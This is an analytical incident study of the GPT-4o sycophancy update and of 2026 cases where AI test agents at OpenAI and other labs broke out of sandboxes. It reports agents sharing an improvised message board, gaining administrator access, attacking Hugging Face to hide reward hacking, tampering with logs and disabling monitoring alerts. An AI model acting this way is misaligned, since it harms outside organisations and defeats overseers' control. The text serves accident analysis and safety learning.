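However, user ratings probably did not create the flattery. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. None of these models was GPT-4o, so the result doesn't establish what effect user ratings had in April 2025. But it fits OpenAI's account well, because the company said its primary signal had been holding flattery back.

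### What each check found

OpenAI put the combined model through several checks before release:

| Check | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts, covering maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether malicious users could do harm; also answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the release |
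| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Expert testers | How the model came across in extended use | Some said that it "felt" slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | | No such check existed |

OpenAI had no check for sycophancy, although it already knew of the risk. Its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the company had not made that work part of its release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Several people had imagined the accident beforehand, as Carroll's strict definition of a precursor requires.

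The A/B tests, which compared the behaviour of users given the new version with that of users who still had the old one, could not fill the gap. One of OpenAI's measures was users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to get good ones. A good result therefore partly showed that the training had worked, and gave little evidence of whether the training had the right goal.

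A small test is also poor at detecting harm that affects a small share of users. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though this does not mean ChatGPT caused them. At that rate, a test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, too few to affect the average rating, while 500 million users would include about 350,000.

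Accounts conflict over what the testers objected to. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But a member of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the New York Times that the team had said the new version felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

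Both accounts may be true if the team discussed the problem on Slack but never formally recorded it as a finding. OpenAI had an interest in making the warning sound vague, while the employees spoke months later, and hindsight bias could have made their doubts seem more specific. If the employees are right, though, OpenAI's managers overruled people who had correctly identified the fault rather than people who only sensed that something was wrong.

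### Why the numbers won

Managers could compare versions of the update using the same metrics. The winning version, which staff called HH, did best with users in A/B tests, and four employees said those users were also more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure at the company. Like the miles Uber wanted from its test cars, it was easy to count and could rise while the product got worse. The testers' remark was not quantified and had no threshold attached. OpenAI's rules also did not treat a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch, so a tester who disliked it could only try to persuade someone.

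OpenAI had reasonable grounds for trusting the A/B test results. Chatbot designers may dislike a tone that ordinary users find helpful, and A/B tests help stop a company from imposing its staff's taste on its customers. A company that delayed a release whenever a tester felt uneasy would delay often, and usually unnecessarily. OpenAI has not said how often its testers had doubts about earlier updates that turned out fine, so outsiders can't tell how seriously it should have taken their doubts about this update.

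However, the A/B tests showed only that users liked the update over a short period, which the testers did not dispute. The testers were judging whether the model followed the Model Spec, and they could notice faults that nobody had decided to measure. Users may well like a model that flatters them, so the good ratings were no reason to think the testers were wrong.

OpenAI later described the decision as a choice between releasing the update and withholding it based on subjective impressions alone. A third option was to test those impressions by measurement. Testers could have collected the replies that bothered them, and colleagues could have counted how often the old and new versions produced similar ones. This might have taken a few days. The company expected the update to be "fairly subtle", so it would have lost little by a short delay.

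### The withdrawal, and what OpenAI changed

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving acceptably. Late that night, it changed the system prompt (instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said that the restored version had "more balanced" behaviour, but this was true only in comparison with the withdrawn update. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version, from late March, was one of these updates, and OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

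There had also been precursor events in March, when Altman and other leaders received odd emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The A/B tests in April were poorly suited to following this up because they compared the new version with the one already in use. If the existing version also flatters people, such a test measures only the latest change and misses the model's total drift.

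In its May account OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, including personality and deception, as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was human judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It also said that it would:

- add sycophancy evaluations to its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

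The promise about human judgement addresses the April decision most directly, but outsiders can hardly check it because they seldom hear about versions a company decides not to release. The evaluations are easier to verify. OpenAI published sycophancy scores for its next main model, GPT-5, in August 2025, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added tests for emotional reliance in October.

The commercial pressure continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the new version was not connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

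### Whether later models flatter less

GPT-5 was probably less sycophantic than GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 0.145 on the company's sycophancy test, where lower is better. The main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and a version that reasons at length before answering scored 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

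OpenAI produced these figures itself, and it compared GPT-5 with the GPT-4o of that summer, not with the withdrawn update. It had also trained GPT-5 using a sycophancy score as a reward signal. If the test used a similar score, part of the measured improvement may come from GPT-5 learning to satisfy the scorer, much as the April model had learned to win thumbs-ups. Outside OpenAI, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but found that it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

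OpenAI updated the default model again on 3 October 2025 after working with more than 170 mental health experts. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says the update cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%. This figure is also the company's own measurement, and it covers more than flattery.

Long conversations were still a weakness a year later. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user press eight recent models over five messages, for example by insisting on a claim without new evidence. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave way or flattered the user in 27.4% of 390 scenarios. Only Grok 4.6 did better, at 26.2%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst, at 64.4%. Of the failures that the automated judge cited, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a test of single replies would have missed nearly all of them.

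These percentages overstate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues chose difficult scenarios. They also did not test GPT-4o, so their results show how much sycophancy remained in 2026 but not how far it had fallen. When they instructed Astra to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failures dropped to 3.1%. But in a separate set of 110 scenarios, its failures to respond properly to the user's feelings rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A prompt that also asked for warmth reduced sycophancy to 8.2% without making the model colder, although they had tuned that prompt to their own test. A company that measured only flattery could therefore release a model that is too cold, much as OpenAI released one that was too flattering.

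### The lawsuits

Bereaved families and several US states have sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. Their claims are unproven. In February 2026 a California court consolidated twelve cases in San Francisco. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports that there were at least 18 related cases by June. A central allegation is that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a single week to launch GPT-4o ahead of a Google announcement in May 2024, almost a year before the update it withdrew.

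The deaths in the best-known cases also occurred outside the few days when the update was in use. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the release. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025, more than three months after the withdrawal. His estate and his mother's are suing separately, and a federal judge ruled in April 2026 that both cases could continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

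Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't establish that ChatGPT caused the crises, since people who are already unwell may turn to a chatbot. But if the families prove their claims, then versions OpenAI kept in service did serious harm, and the April update would look like a precursor event that the company only partly corrected.

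OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026. The day before, a woman with epilepsy had died after following what her parents allege was a ChatGPT plan to stop her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it had since discontinued the model. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and eight more followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Late in 2026, families suing the company were still in court in San Francisco, "learning whether the law can hold the frontier AI developer responsible" (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*).

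## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion, May to July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running code. OpenAI had put these agents in an isolated test environment (a sandbox) to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to get a passing score on a test, though nobody had asked them to attack another company.

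OpenAI's staff had firmer evidence of trouble before this intrusion than before the GPT-4o update, but nobody connected the observations in time. In late May one team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents on the internet when they should not have been. On 27 June on-call staff traced a network alarm to the agents. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken over a server.

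Most of what outsiders know about these warnings comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026. Outside investigators examined what the agents did in July, but not what the company's staff had known or decided.

### Impossible tasks and the first messages

OpenAI trains agents partly by rewarding them for completing practice tasks. Each agent works in its own isolated environment, and in the spring of 2026 many had no internet access. They still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a store of software packages that ran on OpenAI's own servers and could fetch packages from the internet. Many of the agents logged in to the store with the same credential.

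On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents it could reach only through web links. The task was impossible because the agent had no internet access, though OpenAI had not intended this. The agent kept trying for a long time and attempted to get out through the package store. It failed, but it left a file behind. On 12 May another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in the store asking for it. From 13 May other agents found such notes and added their own. The shared credential already allowed them to write to the store, so they did not need to break into anything.

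OpenAI seems to have reconstructed all this after the intrusion, and there is no sign that anyone noticed at the time. The earliest file that OpenAI knows an agent wrote to the store dates from 20 April. Someone could have found the notes by looking through the store or reading the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI monitored such reasoning mainly where its staff used agents for coding, and much less in research. To catch the problem in mid-May, OpenAI would have had to extend that monitoring to training runs before it had a clear reason to.

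Checking the tasks beforehand could also have prevented it. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty tasks, but that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure every problem has a legitimate solution. That is believable, and it means the company should have expected some agents to face impossible tasks. It could have given them an acceptable way to report that they were stuck.

### What one team saw in late May

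By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the package store, partly using information from the message board. The internal team made its observation at around the same time. It had therefore seen two of the main elements of the July intrusion about six weeks early: communication between agents and a way out of the test environment.

It is not clear what the team did next. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the incident response in July did not know about the board or understand why the messages mattered. The team may have thought it was seeing ordinary reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developers did not intend. OpenAI describes this as a common problem that it usually finds and patches. Researchers who often see agents cheat may not recognise another case as a security breach. This would be close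 to what Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance, although OpenAI has not published enough about the team's thinking to confirm it.

OpenAI also had no clear place to send such a report. It later acknowledged that agents' behaviour did not always fit its categories of safety and security incidents. For the warning to have any effect, someone on the research team would have had to recognise a security problem, find the right person in another department, and persuade them to interrupt training runs for several new models.

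Another event on the same day resembled the July intrusion even more closely. Agents in an unrelated experiment, which did have a controlled connection to the web, found six Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public and used them to create files and run a small application on the platform. OpenAI has found no link between this activity and the July intrusion, and it is unclear whether anyone saw it at the time. It still meets a fairly strict definition of a precursor event, because the agents used other people's credentials to act on Hugging Face's systems without permission. The main difference from the July intrusion is that they did not break into the company's own servers.

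### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses, gained administrator control of the package store. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a scan of its research network. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

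This advice has some merit. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so a responder who sees an agent probing a network may reasonably think that it is doing its job, even though the same alarm would be frightening on an ordinary company server. The responders also seem to have missed that the agents had administrator control, since OpenAI first mentions finding evidence of this on 5 July.

However, the test gave the agents no reason to talk to one another, and OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The message board showed that the isolation had failed, regardless of what the agents used the board for. If a rule had required staff to stop the run after any breach of isolation, the on-call employee would have stopped it without having to judge how dangerous the agents were. The rule would have delayed some evaluations. Without it, the employee had to weigh a certain interruption to colleagues'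 work against a danger that had not yet caused any harm that anyone had seen.

Stopping the run might not have been enough, though. OpenAI stopped the agents' activity a week later, and the intrusion still happened. A halt on 27 June would have helped only if the company had used the time to find out why the agents were communicating and whether they would do it again.

### The outage and the repairs

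The agents used the store so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. The following day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account, unauthorised software and changed settings. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt store was running less than six hours after they opened a security incident. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators and restricted the requests they could make. It told the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July and restarted the cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

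OpenAI repaired the damaged server quickly and competently. On 6 July, three attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt store failed. But the agents still shared an internet-connected store and still faced tasks they could not solve. The model that later led the intrusion had also been in training while the message board and the unintended internet access were available. OpenAI found that the model's more serious forms of unauthorised communication had increased during training. Rebuilding the server could erase the messages, but it did not change what the model had learned.

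Accounts differ on whether OpenAI understood at the time that it was removing a message board. Fortune (2026), in an early August report on a talk by OpenAI executives, wrote that the company discovered the messages in early July and revoked the agents' ability to post them. OpenAI later described the clearing of the board as a side effect of the rebuild and said its response leaders had not known about the board. This later account is more detailed but odd, because the responders who handled the 27 June alert had identified the board only eight days earlier. If both accounts are accurate, some people in the security organisation knew about the board but the response leaders did not.

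A longer halt would have required the response leaders to ask why the agents had attacked the server as well as how. They could have answered much of this by talking to the late-May team and the on-call staff, or by reading some of the agents' reasoning. They would then have had to keep an evaluation closed after the engineers had repaired the visible damage. In *What Happened*, the blogger thezvi calls the decision to carry on "utterly insane". That seems too strong for people who thought they had fixed a broken server. It would be fairer if they had known everything their colleagues knew.

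### From the restart to the discovery

The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. This table sets their main actions beside those of the people who might have stopped them:

| Date in July | Agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | | OpenAI restarts the evaluations |
| 8 | Reach the internet; set up a new message board | |
| 9 | Take over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company | |
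| 10 | Find and share 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed | |
| 11 | Run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers | |
| 12 | Gain administrator-level access to groups of servers | |
| 13 | Regain administrator control of OpenAI's package store | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 | | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion |
| 17 | | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether its own data were affected |
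| 19 | Gain control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation |
| 20 | | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the new board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

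Many of the agents had been unable to solve their tasks but had already worked out the answers in an unintended way. They believed that the scorer would check how they had found the answers, so they looked for ways to make their cheating appear legitimate. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although press reports usually give the motive as stealing the answers. The attack did not help the agents, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking another company was probably outside the scope of their task, but they went ahead.

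OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to realise that its own agents were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. On 19 July, the agents' separate attack on OpenAI's research systems triggered an alert. While investigating it, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response. Without the alert, OpenAI might have taken longer to realise that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its investigation, so it would probably have connected the intrusion to OpenAI before long.

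To notice the intrusion sooner, OpenAI needed someone to watch the evaluation while it was running. Thezvi's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* quotes a journalist who says that OpenAI ran its evaluations on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities. Switching off filters that block hacking requests makes sense in a hacking test, since the filters could make a model fail regardless of its ability. But monitoring would not have changed the agents' scores unless someone intervened.

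### A model that OpenAI did pause

On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI also disclosed an earlier case that it had handled more cautiously. A model its staff were using internally had repeatedly tried to escape its test environment and bypass other restrictions. OpenAI took the model offline while developing new safeguards and training it to keep to its instructions, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. These incidents were smaller than the takeover of the package store, and OpenAI acted without an outside company first having to report a break-in.

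So OpenAI could recognise this sort of behaviour as a warning and pause a model despite the disruption. It probably did so in one case and not the other because of where the models were running. Employees relied on the paused model for their work, and OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning had concentrated on such internal use. An agent in an evaluation has no user to complain about it, and its strange behaviour may be mistaken for part of the test. This explanation fits the published facts, but OpenAI has not given it, and it rests on a comparison of only two cases.

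The earlier case also makes the July restart harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew that one of its advanced models would persistently try to escape confinement. Thezvi praised the company for taking that model offline but argued that it had not addressed the cause of the behaviour. If he is right, OpenAI learned to be careful with that model but missed that the lesson applied to how it trained all its models.

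### How the factors combined

The technical factors explain why the agents looked for a way out. ExploitGym contains 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The remaining 700 tasks accounted for only 7%, so an unsolved task was

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

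times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer, which gave a stuck agent more time to try something else.

Fortune (2026) reported in late August that the people who built ExploitGym had suspected some tasks were impossible. OpenAI could have counted the unsolved tasks before the run. Deciding what to do about them would have been harder, because a task that no model has solved may be impossible or just very difficult, and a test of the limits of a model's ability needs difficult tasks. Removing all 198 unsolved tasks would have made the test less useful. A time limit, or an option to report that a task seemed impossible, would have reduced its usefulness less.

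The scoring gave agents little reason to use such an option. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* summarises an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. They found that an agent that could not solve its task received the same failing mark whether it admitted this or got caught cheating. Suppose a pass is worth 1 point and a fail 0, and an agent has a probability p of cheating without getting caught. Its expected score is 0 if it gives up and p if it cheats, so cheating scores better on average even if it works only once in a thousand attempts.

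If getting caught cost the agent c points, its expected score from cheating would be

p − (1 − p) × c

and cheating would pay only if p were greater than c ÷ (1 + c). With a penalty of 4 points, the agent would need a better than 80% chance of success. (These numbers are only an illustration.) But a penalty also rewards agents that hide their cheating well. Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and that about 7% did so in small trials. So OpenAI would have had to get better at catching cheats as well as punishing them.

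A test score does not by itself change a model, so the agents must have learned to cheat during training. OpenAI later found cases where training had rewarded cheating. In one, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and received a good reward. This kind of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the intrusion. In the GPT-4o update, too, OpenAI had rewarded behaviour it did not want.

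The shared credential gave the agents a common place to write, so one agent could pass on a way of cheating that worked and later agents could build on it. Without it, each agent could have used only what it found for itself. Keeping the agents separate had therefore been a safeguard, although OpenAI may have thought of it mainly as a way to keep the test results clean.

The human factor was the on-call staff's advice of 27 June. It is the most visible mistake because someone looked at the evidence and made a decision, but the on-call staff had not created the conditions that contributed to it. They had no rule for when to stop a run, and the May team's observation had apparently not reached them. They were also judging an alarm from a test designed to produce alarming behaviour. A different person on call might have stopped the run, but a company that relies on this will eventually have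 someone on call who does not.

The organisational failure to pass on what staff knew did the most to turn these conditions into an intrusion. In May, the research team knew that agents were communicating and reaching the internet. In June, the responders knew about the message board and its connection with ExploitGym. In July, the leaders knew that someone had taken over the server. Each fact alone could look like a nuisance or a fault that an engineer had already fixed. Together they showed that a group of agents had broken out, shared its methods and taken control of OpenAI's equipment. The pattern resembles the one Barry Turner described in his disaster inquiries, although this incubation period lasted weeks rather than years.

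OpenAI was slow to change its view of the intrusion. Its incident page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, says that the company first understood the intrusion primarily as a security issue and later concluded that the cause was misalignment, meaning that the models pursued their tasks in ways that conflicted with what their developers wanted. The response leaders had also treated the July outage as a security problem, which explains why they repaired the server and left the model alone.

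### OpenAI's response, and whether it worked

OpenAI stopped using ExploitGym on 20 July. It shut down the family of models behind the intrusion by 23 July, except for one copy that it found and stopped on 29 July. It then rebuilt much of its research infrastructure, put risky agents behind two separate layers of network controls and began monitoring agents' reasoning during training and evaluation.

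Under a new rule, OpenAI expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The rule addresses the decision of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. It would have required the run to stop unless someone could show that it was safe. OpenAI is also defining which behaviours staff must escalate and who has the authority to stop a run, which should make it easier for a team like the one in May to get a response.

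OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Even if this is true, it is weak evidence that the system will catch the next incident, because the company used what it learned from the intrusion to improve its detection of this type of behaviour. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitor's developers had not seen when they built it. OpenAI also reports that the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that it gives its customers. That is encouraging for customers, but the intrusion came from a research model that was running without those instructions and software.

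Many more incidents came to light in the autumn. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 7 September that a group of agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, in events that closely resembled the build-up to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. By late September, the company had notified dozens of outside organisations about its agents' behaviour, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Agents had bypassed access controls, used exposed credentials and left unwanted posts on websites. Some had also sent training and evaluation data to outside services, though OpenAI said this happened before it introduced the new safeguards. These discoveries show that the Hugging Face intrusion was part of a wider problem, but they provide little evidence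 about whether the repairs worked.

A better test came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent a query to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported that month. OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause training and other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. At the end of the month, OpenAI said it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety problems.

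The agents' isolation had therefore failed again, in the same basic way, within two months of the repairs. OpenAI responded much better this time. In May and June, it had let its agents continue for weeks after staff first saw them on the internet. In September, it stopped the run and halted related work within days, with no report of serious damage. The new safeguards seem to have made the company quicker to react without making its test environments secure.

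A disclosure in October also raises doubts about detection. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI had found that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's plan depends on staff receiving an alert and then deciding whether to pause, so if an agent suppresses the alert, staff cannot make that decision. The finding does at least mean that OpenAI was looking for the problem.

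### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material they reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

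They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, about matters such as which models took part, what the agents were reasoning and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. The terms excluded:

- the message boards in training from May onwards
- the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards
- the company's own investigation and planned repairs
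- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

These exclusions cover most of what an accident investigator would want to know about precursors. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB was free to examine Uber's management as well as its car. Wijk and colleagues could describe how hundreds of agents organised an attack, but they had no mandate to ask why the on-call staff let the run continue or what the May team had told its managers. OpenAI's account of those decisions remains unconfirmed.

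OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the terms, and it commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators needed the models because they had roughly 1,300 very long records to read. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack.

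Critics objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. They wanted outside investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, required by law if companies would not agree to it. Wijk and colleagues had anticipated some of this criticism. They wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stood by their conclusions, and said that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those marked in the text.

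The investigators' openness makes the report more credible on the questions it answers. They also had good reason to value the access. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice with more data, and each time they substantially revised their findings. A hostile investigator without legal powers would probably have seen much less. But the investigators' defence also confirms the critics' point that people who need a company's goodwill to get into the next investigation have a reason to be gentle in this one, even if they never write anything false.

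### Whether OpenAI should have seen it coming

A court may get to examine what the outside investigators could not. In August, 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement said OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, but the company never intended to release the main model. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. He wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up profits from those he considers risky.

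*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Other companies did have similar incidents that year, but this does not explain why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July.

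OpenAI did not need to predict the details of the attack to stop the run. It only needed to notice that agents it had isolated were talking to one another and using the internet, and its staff had noticed both. The company has conceded that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight bias does make it easy to call the intrusion "entirely foreseeable" in November. In June, nobody could have confidently named Hugging Face as the target or predicted that 700 agents would join an attack.

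According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which cites NBC News, the complaint also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times and had made 27 of these incidents public. If these numbers are right, they make it easier to understand why nobody stopped the run in June, since a responder who has seen dozens of escapes end harmlessly has some reason to expect the next one to do the same. But they also make it unlikely that OpenAI was surprised that its test environments leaked.

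## Test agents that reached real systems at Anthropic, Meta and Google, 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records and found that its agents had also broken into real organisations. Meta confirmed a similar breach on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed three such breaches on 18 September, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

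The breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google all happened in tests run by Irregular, a start-up that several leading AI developers use to evaluate their models before release. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The agents should have had no internet access, but they did, and a few attacked real companies. The Hugging Face intrusion did not involve Irregular.

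Most of the facts in the table come from the organisations themselves, including Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and OpenAI (2026). The last row is based on the *Incident Report* of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose agents also acted against real targets, in a test that did not involve Irregular.

| Organisation | Event | Discovered | Disclosed | Configuration error | Contractor | Consequence |
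|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January | August | September | Internet left open | Irregular | Agent broke into outside systems |
| Anthropic | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | Internet left open | Irregular | Three organisations breached; data taken |
| Google | May | Late July | 18 September | Internet left open | Irregular | Three companies breached; Google reports no damage |
| Meta | Not stated | Late July | 5 August | Internet left open | Irregular | One company breached |
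| OpenAI | Not stated | 29 July | 4 August | Internet left open | Irregular | One website breached |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August | None; internet open on purpose | None | 19 unsanctioned actions; no known harm |

### One contractor and an open connection

In mid-August the contractor, Irregular, published *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which traces the incidents to a single exercise. Irregular's engineers had invented a name for the target company but missed a little-known website that already used it. Because the exercise had an open internet connection, a few agents found that website and attacked it. Several of Irregular's customers ran their models through this exercise, so agents from competing developers attacked the same website.

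The developers all relied on the same firm to isolate their test environments. This shared dependence is a common cause, meaning one condition that disables several safeguards that were assumed to fail independently. It is a better explanation than any sudden change in the models for why the failures came so close together.

The shared name cannot explain every case. Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different exercises, and only one of them involved the name. In two of Google's three cases, its Gemini model found other companies' credentials in a public repository, according to Sabin. All the cases involved an open connection, so Irregular's description of the problem seems too narrow.

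The companies call the open connection a misconfiguration, but Anthropic also blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on how to run tests that typically had internet access. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled access because real attackers use the internet. Its staff may therefore have considered an open connection normal while Anthropic's staff were writing a prompt that told the agent it had none. Each side may have done its part as it understood it, but neither checked the connection.

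The prompt also gave the agents a reason to treat any real system they reached as part of the exercise. Anthropic now wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if someone has left the connection open, which would make the old wording false.

### Why nobody noticed for months

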